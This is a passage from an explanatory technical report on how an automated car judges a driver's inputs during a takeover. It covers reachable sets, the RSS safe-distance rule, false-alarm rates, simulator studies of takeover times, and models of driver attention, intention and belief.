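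A driver can also brake and steer at once, which allows an even later escape than steering alone, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). But the machine can't assume full braking and full steering together, because both use the same tyre grip. Braking at 8 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² requires a total of 9.4 m/s², near the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) avoids this problem by calculating the two manoeuvres separately and treating a collision as avoidable if either one works. This method is simpler, but it can miss escapes that need both.

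### States with no escape left

Reachable sets extend this reasoning to any combination of position, heading and speed, which engineers call a state. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the car can no longer avoid a crash. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines it for two cars as the states from which even the best possible control of one car cannot prevent a collision within a given time if the other does the worst it can. *Computation of avoidance regions for driver assistance systems* (2019) instead computes the states from which the car can still reach a target area without hitting anything.

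Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, express the test for a single car and an obstacle as

V(x) = min over u of [ max over τ of h(x_τ) ]

Here x is the present state, u is a sequence of steering and pedal inputs, and h is a function that is negative while the car is clear of the obstacle and zero or positive in a collision. For each possible sequence, the formula finds the highest value of h, which marks the worst moment. V is the lowest of these values. If V is negative, at least one sequence avoids the crash, and if it is zero or positive, none does. In the worked example, V reaches zero at 39 metres if u includes only braking, and at 22 metres if it includes steering.

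The machine can judge a driver's input by calculating the state the car would be in a fraction of a second after obeying it, then checking V at that state. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a general mechanism like this, called a safety filter. A monitor checks whether a fallback manoeuvre would still work after a proposed action, and the filter replaces the action if it would not. They propose it for the outputs of AI systems, but in a car the proposed action could come from the driver. The check makes sense only if the machine can still take control a moment later. If it can't because of the handoff, the machine has to predict whether the driver will find the remaining way to avoid the danger.

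Calculating V exactly is slow, and the work grows steeply with the number of variables in the state. Engineers can calculate it in advance and store the results for the car to look up. Zhao and colleagues, who use six variables, instead trained a neural network to approximate V. They recorded more than 300 avoidance attempts by four drivers and expanded these to 31 million samples by data augmentation, which creates altered copies of real data. The approximation is fast enough for a moving car, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to the exact V.

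### The safe-distance rule

A car can also keep enough distance that it should never need a last-moment escape. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this idea into Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

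d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) }

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. Under the formula's assumptions, the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_max, and the rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ before braking at b_min or harder. If ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 6 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s², a car at 25 m/s must stay at least 30 metres behind another at the same speed, or 69 metres behind a stationary vehicle.

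RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars side by side in their own lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are safe until one drifts towards the other. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an academic introduction, that the rules are meant to guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. The guarantee depends on the theorem's assumptions, so if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the rear car can obey the rule and still hit it.

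With the figures used so far, the tests give very different answers about the car approaching at 25 m/s:

| Distance to the stationary obstacle | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 83 m | TTC reaches the warning threshold in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* |
| 69 m | The car reaches the minimum RSS distance |
| 50 m | TTC reaches the emergency steering threshold |
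| 39 m | Braking alone can only just prevent the crash |
| 22 m | Steering alone can only just prevent the crash |

A driver 60 metres from the obstacle has broken the RSS rule but can still stop comfortably short of it, so a breach is a poor reason to refuse an input. RSS also allows swerves, since one of its five basic rules requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The swerve at 30 metres would satisfy that rule if the next lane were empty, but not if another car were there.

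### Worst-case and probabilistic prediction

All these tests depend on what the machine assumes other people will do. If it kept the driver out of every place another car might reach, known as that car's forward reachable set, it would block almost every lane change in traffic. Suppose the other car in case A can accelerate in any direction at up to 5 m/s². After one second it could be 2.5 metres from its expected position, and after two seconds 10 metres. Motorway lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so the set soon covers several of them.

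Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, trace this excess of caution to a missing ingredient. The forward set does not allow for the car's ability to watch what the other driver does and respond. The backward set does. For a human-driven car H and an automated car R, they define it as

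A(t) = { x : ∃ u_H, ∀ u_R, ∃ s ∈ [t, 0], x(s) ∈ T }

A relative state x is in the set if the human could behave in some way (u_H) that leads to a collision (T) within the time horizon, whatever the automated car does (u_R). Time runs backwards from zero, so t is negative. The definition still assumes the worst possible behavior from the human, but the automated car has to act only when it is about to lose its last way of avoiding a collision.

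Worst-case assumptions can cause trouble in RSS too. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. With the figures above, it would follow at 69 metres instead of 30. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally under this assumption, and they want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

A probabilistic model instead estimates how likely each behaviour is, so the car need not prepare for a nearby driver suddenly veering across three lanes. Leung and colleagues point out that such a model may miss dangerous acts because they are rare, and that it is usually too slow to recalculate when someone acts unexpectedly. They therefore let a probabilistic planner choose the path while a controller, running 100 times a second, made sure the car could still escape the worst case. They tested this on a full-size car in trials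 where two cars starting side by side had to swap lanes. The automated car avoided a collision even when the other car acted dangerously.

Bajcsy and Fisac describe an adjustable compromise in which designers limit the set of human actions that the machine must prepare for. Designers might assume, for instance, that a person won't knowingly do something harmful. That assumption about the car's own driver would prevent many mistaken refusals, because people rarely steer into another car they have seen. Relying on it would be wrong in case A, where the driver hasn't seen the other car, so the limit has to depend on an estimate of what the driver is aware of.

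### False alarms and the value of waiting

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous inputs are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 sharp steering or pedal inputs would cause a crash, and the machine flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million sharp inputs, 100 are dangerous and the machine flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. If it refused everything it flagged, about 99% of its refusals would be false alarms.

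In general, the chance that a flagged input is really dangerous is

P = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

where p is the share of inputs that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous inputs that the machine flags, and f is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. For half the flags to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A machine that predicted every one but also raised a false alarm once in 1,000 hours would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each fatal accident. Counting less serious crashes, which are much more common, would lower this ratio.

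Dangerous inputs are probably also more common just after an emergency takeover request. If one sharp input in 100 were dangerous then, half the flags from the 99% detector would be correct. One in 100 is a guess, but it illustrates why a detector that would be useless on an ordinary commute might be worth having during a handoff.

Waiting helps for the same reason. A driver heading straight for the obstacle at 60 metres may be about to brake. At 40 metres, an attentive driver would almost certainly have started braking or be about to swerve, and at 25 metres few harmless explanations remain. The machine has also tracked the obstacle for longer, so a momentary sensor error is less likely to explain the alarm. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision system, reduces unnecessary interventions in much the same way.

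Waiting longer leaves the machine less room to correct its own errors. Suppose it waits until it is 39 metres from an obstacle because it expects to brake at 8 m/s², but the road is damp and the tyres manage only 6 m/s². The car then needs 52 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 12.5 m/s. If the machine waits until 22 metres, braking cannot prevent a crash even on a dry road. It would have to swerve by itself into another lane, which is safe only if it has judged that lane correctly.

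### What the driver and the machine can each miss

Sensors can cover every side of a car at once and measure the speed of an approaching vehicle more precisely than a person glancing in a mirror. But a driver can recognise a strip of tyre, or guess that a child may follow a ball into the road. In case B, the machine could calculate reachable sets perfectly and still refuse the right input, because its calculations would leave out the debris on the road.

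Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, 323 of which involved a car rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, about 30%, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late, or had data that did not match the video. A machine that judged the driver by those signals might have found no reason for the driver to brake. The researchers selected these takeovers for being critical, so the 30% is not a general failure rate for sensors. They also could not tell whether the sensor, the tracking software or the carmaker's controller was responsible.

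A sudden input from the driver is therefore some evidence that the machine has missed something. It deserves more weight if the driver was watching the road. In the motorway case with both a tyre and a second car, the machine would need to combine the driver's evidence with its own, because each has detected only one of the hazards.

*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes a way to guide the driver's attention when the driver has to take over because of a hazard that the machine has no label for. The car would track the driver's gaze and use sounds and a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view, to draw attention to the relevant part of the scene. The proposal is conceptual, and it wouldn't help with a tyre that the sensors had missed.

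### Adding the driver to the calculation

Zhao and colleagues built a safety assessment that scores the driver's input u_d against the best one available:

score = Q(x, u_d) / V(x)

Q is the value that V would take if the car first carried out the driver's input and then did the best it could. V and Q are both negative while the car can still escape. A score near 1 means that the driver's input is almost as good as the best one. The machine sets the score to 0 if the input would make a crash unavoidable. It intervenes more as the score falls and as the car nears the boundary of the states from which it cannot escape.

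In simulations with a poor driver (a score of 0.3), the system avoided a collision in 93.4% of attempts, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for two other methods. At a score of 0.7, all three avoided every collision, so the system's advantage came from helping poor drivers.

The team also tested a real car at 12.5 m/s, with an obstacle appearing 15 metres ahead. The shared control steered around it more smoothly than the driver alone. But braking at 8 m/s² from that speed would stop the car in about 10 metres, so the test does not show that steering was necessary. In a harsher test with two drivers, the system prevented both collisions, while the comparison method let one car scrape the obstacle.

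The score also covers only hazards the machine has detected, so a driver who swerves round a tyre that the sensors missed gets no credit for avoiding it.

Wang and Zhou used a driver model to assess the automation rather than the driver. They took the speed at which the automated car was closing on the vehicle ahead, divided by the gap, and compared it with the figure a typical human driver would have produced from the same state one second earlier. For every 0.01 per second by which the car exceeded the human figure, the odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. Takeovers like these give only a little information about danger. The comparison improved predictions of takeovers only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

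A model can also estimate how dangerous the situation looks to the driver. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) calculates a risk for each object in traffic and multiplies it by the driver's sensitivity to that object. If a car in the left lane posed a large risk but the driver's sensitivity to it was close to zero, that would be some evidence that the driver didn't know it was there.

*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a safety filter for motor racing that changes the driver's actions as little as possible. The filter uses reachability and control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions for staying inside a safe set. By design, it does not model the driver's intentions, so a wrong guess about what the driver wants cannot affect it, but it also cannot treat a swerve as a sign of an unseen hazard.

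A car that models its driver may change the behavior it is trying to measure. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) gives the example of a driver looking at a blocked lane at roadworks. An unprompted look is some evidence that the driver understood the situation, but if the car had just asked about the lane, the same look may show only that the driver heard the question.

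## How well people drive just after taking over

A driver's swerve can be evidence of a hazard that the sensors missed, but only if the driver has looked at the road and understood it. After a takeover request, people usually touch the controls before they understand the traffic, and they may understand the traffic before they can steer normally.

### The stages of regaining control

Researchers usually report takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, counted an input as deliberate once the driver turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way. Smaller movements mainly steadied the car.

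In simulator experiments with warnings of five and seven seconds, drivers first looked at the road after about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. They typically made their first deliberate input between two and four seconds after the request. The moment a driver understands the scene is harder to time because it isn't visible, so researchers look for indirect signs, such as whether the driver checked the mirrors before changing lanes. To judge whether someone is steering normally, they need to compare that person with people who drove by hand throughout.

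A hand on the wheel is a poor sign that the driver is ready. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time to their first deliberate input varies much more. In the simulator experiment of *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, especially in their reflexive responses, but awareness was not the strongest influence on how well they then drove.

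### Five seconds' warning or seven

Gold and colleagues tested almost the same manoeuvre as in case A of the motorway example. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing a crash, and the car issued a takeover request. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreckage and half had seven. Another 17 people drove the same road by hand, with no warning. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones.

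With five seconds' warning, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds' warning, they braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65, so they spent part of the extra time deciding what to do and the rest doing it. In the five-second condition, people driving by hand responded about 1.2 seconds after the crash came into view, excluding one driver who changed lanes early.

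Drivers who had been using the automation also handled the car more roughly than people driving by hand. Their peak acceleration, which combines braking and swerving, averaged 6.8 m/s² after a five-second warning, compared with 2.9 m/s² for the manual drivers. With a seven-second warning, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². The two warned groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that two more seconds of warning made their driving smoother.

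Three of the 15 drivers with five seconds' warning were so pressed for time that they stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. That 20% rate of poor inputs is far higher than the 1% used in the earlier false-alarm example, although not all of these inputs would have caused a crash. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

Fewer than half of the drivers in each group looked over their shoulder before moving into the middle lane. The researchers had left that lane empty, so this did no harm, but a car in the blind spot would have put those who didn't look in case A. The drivers with less warning responded sooner but drove worse, so a machine can't treat a fast response as a sign of competence.

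### When there is no hurry

Drivers take much longer to take over when no hazard forces them to act. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied 26 people in a simulator who took over in ordinary motorway traffic without a hazard ahead, sometimes while reading a newspaper and sometimes while monitoring the system. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers were aged 20 to 52 and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at a simulated 70 mph. At that speed, the car would have covered about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they had a newspaper.

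These takeover times partly measure how willing people were to hurry. Someone who took 25 seconds to put down a newspaper might have done it in five if the car had been about to crash. So a slow response to a routine request is weak evidence that the driver is unfit.

### What slows drivers down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover times for 520 experimental conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so its drivers had little reason to rush.

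Zhang and colleagues then compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which keeps differences between laboratories from distorting the result.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | More than five |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed before the request instead of staying alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
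| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s | More than five |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | More than five |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they are holding a phone than when they are using a mounted screen, probably because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and processing the request. Talking on the phone delays them less. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, included in the review by Liang and colleagues, a phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds to young drivers' average times. Dense traffic added about a second, whether or not the driver was on the phone. A hasty lane change is also more likely to hit someone in dense traffic.

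Drowsiness is probably worse than any of these, but researchers know less about it. Only a few studies had volunteers close their eyes, and those volunteers weren't necessarily sleepy. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of drowsiness itself because too few studies had recorded it.

Age has no consistent effect on takeovers. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between young and old drivers. Li and colleagues found that, among drivers who had been reading, older ones took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones 3.61. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and taking over promptly even when they don't have to. These results give little support for a car trusting its driver less because of age alone.

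### The slow tail

A car that allows only enough time for the average driver will give many others too little. Körber's young drivers who were on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. They were driving at 120 km/h and had seven seconds' warning. Stopping from that speed at a deceleration of 8 m/s² takes 69 metres, so a driver must be braking fully within 4.9 seconds of the request. The average driver has more than a second to spare, but one who is a standard deviation slower has almost none.

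Takeover times are skewed, though, with a few people taking much longer than the rest. A log-normal distribution has this kind of long tail on the slow side. If these drivers' times followed one with the same mean and standard deviation, about 14% of drivers would respond too late to stop, and 1.6% would still not have responded when the car reached the obstacle. Some of the 14% could steer round it, but only if the next lane was free. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted the averages from their studies better than a normal curve, but it may not fit the times of individual drivers.

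Takeover times also tend to vary more in conditions that slow drivers down. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the mean takeover time and its standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82. The published averages leave out people who never reacted, so the range of response times looks narrower than it is. In *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton told The Engineer that designers have to accommodate the full range.

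One remedy is to warn every driver earlier. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds. To give a 15-second warning at 120 km/h, the car must recognise the problem 500 metres away. It can do this for a motorway exit on its map, but often not for debris. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms. Liang and colleagues propose instead that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over in the current traffic, then add a buffer. From the warnings that past studies recommended, they calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction.

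### When the steering feels different

A driver who last steered at 50 km/h in town may get control back at 120 km/h on a motorway, where the same turn of the wheel moves the car sideways much more sharply. *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of such a change in a real car on a track.

Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford, where the researchers built the car, reports that the 22 participants drove a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change, after which the car drove itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers altered the steering for the next ten. In one version, they changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so drivers had to turn the steering wheel only 2 degrees instead of 15 to turn the road wheels one degree. The drivers knew about the change and could try out the steering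 on the straight, but they still turned too far or not far enough and wobbled as they corrected. When the researchers restored the original ratio for the last six runs, they turned the wheel too little for the lane change. None of them left the course.

Drivers did not need a similar adjustment period when the researchers changed the force needed to turn the wheel. Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, concluded that people adapt their steering to the wheel's angle rather than its resistance. She also had drivers steer a car that imitated handling on an icy road, and found that how much they had to adapt depended on their driving style.

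The steering-ratio test was severe. The researchers made the steering 7.5 times as sensitive, whereas in a simple model of a car, doubling the speed quadruples the sideways acceleration from a given wheel angle. Steering errors after an ordinary handoff are therefore probably smaller. They still matter when a machine has to judge the driver's input, because a driver can swerve in the right direction but too far. If the machine rejected the swerve entirely, it would also discard the driver's correct decision.

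### Simulators and real roads

Real drivers would probably be slower to take over than the times above suggest, because nearly all of those times come from simulators, where drivers know that something is going to happen. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a request every 30 to 45 seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers did memory tasks of varying difficulty in three densities of traffic, and the request came at a random time between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. They couldn't predict the exact moment, but a real driver might go for weeks without an emergency request. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many participants had practice, which alone makes people about a second faster.

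Simulators may also make people slower, because a driver who faces no danger has less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant difference in average takeover times between simple and sophisticated simulators, but drivers face no danger in either, and only five of their studies used a real car. They argue that if holding a phone delays takeover in a simulator, it may also do so on the road, even if the exact number of seconds differs.

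The available road data show faster responses. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate that the average response time in these was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But test drivers are supposed to watch the road, and if these drivers did, their times may not apply to someone looking up from a phone. The model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their data also predicts faster responses from drivers who are supervising the car. With other conditions held constant, it predicts an average of 1.62 seconds for drivers supervising a Level 2 system, compared with 2.15 seconds at higher levels of automation.

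Wang and Zhou recorded ordinary drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads, so no emergency was staged and the danger was real. Many of the drivers took over without being asked, so their responses couldn't be timed from a request. Wang and Zhou instead measured when each driver first acted relative to when the automation switched off. These drivers were supposed to be supervising the car, so their responses can't show how a driver absorbed in a film would handle an urgent request at Level 3.

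### One, three and ten seconds after the request

None of these experiments measured how reliable a driver's inputs are at each second after a request to take over. The estimates below for one and three seconds are interpolations from their results, and the estimate for ten seconds goes beyond the emergency data.

A driver who was using a tablet is unlikely to make a deliberate input one second after an urgent request. Gold's drivers with five seconds' warning first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34 seconds, so one second would be about three standard deviations early. The tablet user would have been looking at the road for a few tenths of a second at most. The input more likely comes from a driver who was already watching the road, or from one who was startled and grabbed the wheel. The car should take the first driver's input seriously and be wary of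 the second's, but it needs a record of where the driver was looking before the request to tell them apart.

By three seconds, many drivers in an emergency have started to act and have been looking at the road for about two seconds. They are more likely to have seen what is ahead than what is behind. A sudden swerve at this point is therefore fair evidence of a hazard ahead, such as the tyre in case B, but weak evidence that the next lane is clear. The car could reasonably rely on the driver's reaction to the tyre and on its own sensors for the vehicle approaching on the left. It should also allow for the driver steering too sharply, which is especially likely if the car's speed has changed a lot since the driver last held the wheel.

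Gold's drivers had only five or seven seconds before they would have reached the wreckage, so their results don't directly cover inputs at ten seconds. Someone who has been steering and checking the mirrors for most of those ten seconds has probably recovered much of their awareness of the traffic. Their steering may take longer to recover, because Russell's drivers relearned it by making lane changes, and ten seconds on a straight road give little practice. A driver who has done nothing ten seconds after an urgent request may be asleep or ill, but after a routine request they may still be putting away a newspaper.

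## How the machine judges the driver's attention, intention and skill

The car can't distinguish a sleeping driver from one who is still putting away a newspaper using only the time since its takeover request. It can also use measurements from a camera aimed at the driver's face and from sensors in the steering wheel and pedals. A driver model uses these measurements to estimate whether the driver is attentive, what the driver is trying to do, and whether the driver can do it.

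A driver can rate well on one of these estimates and poorly on another. A learner may watch the road closely and choose the right way round an obstacle, then lose control in the swerve. An alert driver may mean to brake but press the accelerator. If the car combined the estimates into one readiness score, it couldn't distinguish a driver who needs help with the steering from one who is steering skilfully towards a car they haven't seen.

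### Signals from the driver's body and controls

| Signal | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head direction | Whether the driver has looked at the road, a mirror or a phone | People can look straight at a car without noticing it |
| Eyelids | Drowsiness, if the eyes close slowly or for long periods | Drivers also squint in bright sun |
| Hands and grip | Readiness to steer, or a startled grab | A resting hand may feel the same to the sensor as a ready one |
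| Pedal speed | An emergency stop, or a stamp on the wrong pedal | Drivers sometimes floor the accelerator on purpose |
| Steering pattern | A planned lane change, or poor control if the corrections are large | Crosswinds and ruts call for similar corrections |

To track gaze, software finds the driver's eyes in each camera image, estimates their direction and works out whether the driver is looking through the windscreen, at a mirror or at something in their lap. A single image is weak evidence of attention, so the software also keeps a running record, such as the share of the last ten seconds the driver spent looking at the road, or the time since they last checked the left mirror.

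A car may need several minutes of blinks to judge whether a driver is drowsy, while a swerve is over in a second or two. The car therefore has to estimate drowsiness before it issues the takeover request, then update that estimate from what the driver's hands and feet do next. Ruzena Bajcsy's slides, *Cars, Drivers and the Road*, cover work at Berkeley that included contact sensing on the steering wheel. They list as an open problem which measurements a car can process in under a second.

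A gaze record also helps the machine work out what the driver could have seen. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* analysed crashes and near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving, and found that the angle between the road and the driver's last glance was critical to the driver's decision. Models based on looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, also matched drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models.

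An object of width W at distance s fills an angle of about W/s in the driver's view. If the car closes on it at speed c, that angle grows at a rate of

W c / s²

To a driver approaching at 25 m/s, a stationary obstacle 1.8 metres wide appears to widen by about a quarter of a degree per second at 100 metres and about one degree per second at 50 metres. A driver who glanced up at 100 metres and went back to a phone could easily have missed that the obstacle was stationary. If the machine has recorded when the driver looked up, it can calculate how strong the cue was at that moment.

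### Classifiers of driver state

Researchers usually estimate attention from signals with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. They record people driving normally and then while texting, and train the program to distinguish the two. For a new driver, it might then estimate an 80% probability of distraction. Distracting people on a real road is dangerous, so much of the data comes from simulators. Driggs-Campbell, Bellegarda and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Design for Human-in-the-Loop Driving Simulations*, describe a simulator that moves on four axes and has controls that push back against the driver, built partly so that researchers can run distraction experiments safely.

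Overall accuracy can be almost meaningless for a classifier that judges whether a driver is attentive. If drivers are attentive 95% of the time, a program that always reports "attentive" is right 95% of the time and never catches a distracted driver. The useful figures are the share of distracted drivers a classifier catches and the share of attentive drivers it wrongly flags.

Both figures also depend on where the car is and what the driver is doing. In an NHTSA comparison of four distraction-detection algorithms of increasing complexity, performance varied with the type of road and the distracting task. Texting pulls the eyes down, while a phone call or a daydream can leave them on the road. On a winding road everyone steers constantly, so steering corrections are less useful for judging the driver than on a straight one. A classifier that detects texting well on a simulated motorway may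 therefore do much worse on other roads or with other distractions.

### Predicting the driver's path

A driver's attentiveness doesn't reveal where the driver wants to go. The simplest systems treat the driver's input as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and prepare for anything the driver might do without trying to infer intention. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives Volvo's City Safety as a successful example. Below 35 miles per hour, the system calculated everywhere the car could be in the next 500 milliseconds and checked whether a detected object lay inside that area.

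At higher speeds the area becomes so large that the system would intervene constantly. Half a second is also too short a warning on a motorway, since a car at 25 m/s covers 12.5 metres in that time and needs about 39 metres to stop. To predict further ahead without flagging every lane change, the machine has to ignore manoeuvres the driver could make but probably won't.

In *Safe semi-autonomous control with enhanced driver modeling* (2012), Vasudevan, Shia and colleagues proposed judging the driver by watching their posture. One part of their system used posture to predict the car's path, and another decided when the controller should step in, since stepping in earlier allows gentler manoeuvres. *Semiautonomous Vehicular Control Using Driver Modeling* (2014), by Shia and colleagues, describes a real-time version that corrected the driver's input. Both papers report that, in experiments with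 several drivers, using posture improved measures of how informative the predictions were and how useful the interventions were.

For a 2017 paper, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues collected 1,000 simulated lane changes from ten drivers on a two-lane road with up to three other vehicles. The drivers used the indicator to mark when they decided to change lanes, and a classifier learned to predict that decision from the surrounding traffic. For each intention, staying in the lane or changing, an algorithm found the narrowest band that contained a chosen share of the recorded paths.

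They tested the bands on other paths. Accuracy is the share of those paths that stayed inside the band. Precision measures how much smaller the band is than a generic prediction based only on the car's speed, so 0 means no smaller and 1 means a single exact path.

| Share of recorded paths the band had to contain | Staying in lane: accuracy | Staying in lane: precision | Changing lanes: accuracy | Changing lanes: precision |
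|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 0.64 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.72 | 68% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.91 | 48% | 0.75 |

The model worked well for drivers who stayed in their lane. For lane changes, the widest band was only 11% smaller than the generic prediction, and 16% of the paths still left it. A car that treated every path outside the band as abnormal would misjudge about one ordinary lane change in six. The bands were also too narrow, since one built to hold 90% of paths held only about 70% of new ones. Many of the misses were probably small, though. Paths strayed outside the 90% band by a cumulative 0.17 metres for drivers staying in their lane and 1.49 metres for those changing lanes.

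These results are less impressive than the "extremely high accuracy" that *Improved driver modeling for human-in-the-loop vehicular control* (2015) claimed for predictions that accounted for the driver's mental state, although the two experiments differed. They also come from planned lane changes at 15 to 20 m/s (54 to 72 km/h). A driver dodging a strip of tyre at 120 km/h is unlikely to indicate first, and his path may not resemble any in the data. According to Bajcsy and Fisac, safety guarantees based on models of people that work across different situations are still an open problem.

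### What the driver believes

In case A of the motorway example, the driver turns into an occupied lane because he thinks it is empty. A machine that assumed he knew about the other car would have to conclude that he wanted to hit it. Critch and Krueger make the same point with the example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with an allergy. An intern would sensibly infer that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy. If the intern assumed that she knew everything relevant, he or she would suspect the doctor of wanting to harm the patient or decide that the allergy had gone.

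The machine can estimate what someone wants and what they believe together. For a single action a, the probability of a goal g and a belief b is

P(g, b | a) ∝ P(g) P(b) P(a | g, b)

if the goal and the belief are independent beforehand. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a longer version for sequences of actions. Its program lists every combination of goal and starting state, gives each a weight, and multiplies the weight by the probability of each new action under that combination. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the person being watched knows the true state of the world. A car couldn't make that assumption, since the driver's ignorance is exactly what it needs to detect.

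Suppose the driver turns sharply left. The prior probabilities and the chances of a sharp turn below are invented to show the method.

| What the driver wants | What the driver believes about the left lane | Probability before the turn | Chance of a sharp left turn | Probability after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To dodge something ahead | It is clear | 5% | 60% | 67% |
| To dodge something ahead | It is occupied | 5% | 20% | 22% |
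| To overtake as usual | It is clear | 45% | 1% | 10% |
| To overtake as usual | It is occupied | 45% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The turn raises the probability that the driver is dodging something from 10% to 90%, so the machine should treat it as evidence of an object that its sensors have missed. The turn also raises the probability that the driver thinks the left lane is clear from 50% to about 78%, but a driver who never looked left could easily be wrong about that.

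People also hold mistaken beliefs about how a machine responds to them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer these from behaviour. They assume that a person chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum covers all available actions a′, and Q measures how good the person expects an action to be, given how they think the controls work. A bad action can therefore be a sensible one based on a wrong idea of the controls. The program first watches the person do tasks whose goals it knows, and finds the version of the controls under which those actions would have made most sense. When the person later does something new, it uses that version to work out where they were trying to go, and then chooses the action that would really take them there.

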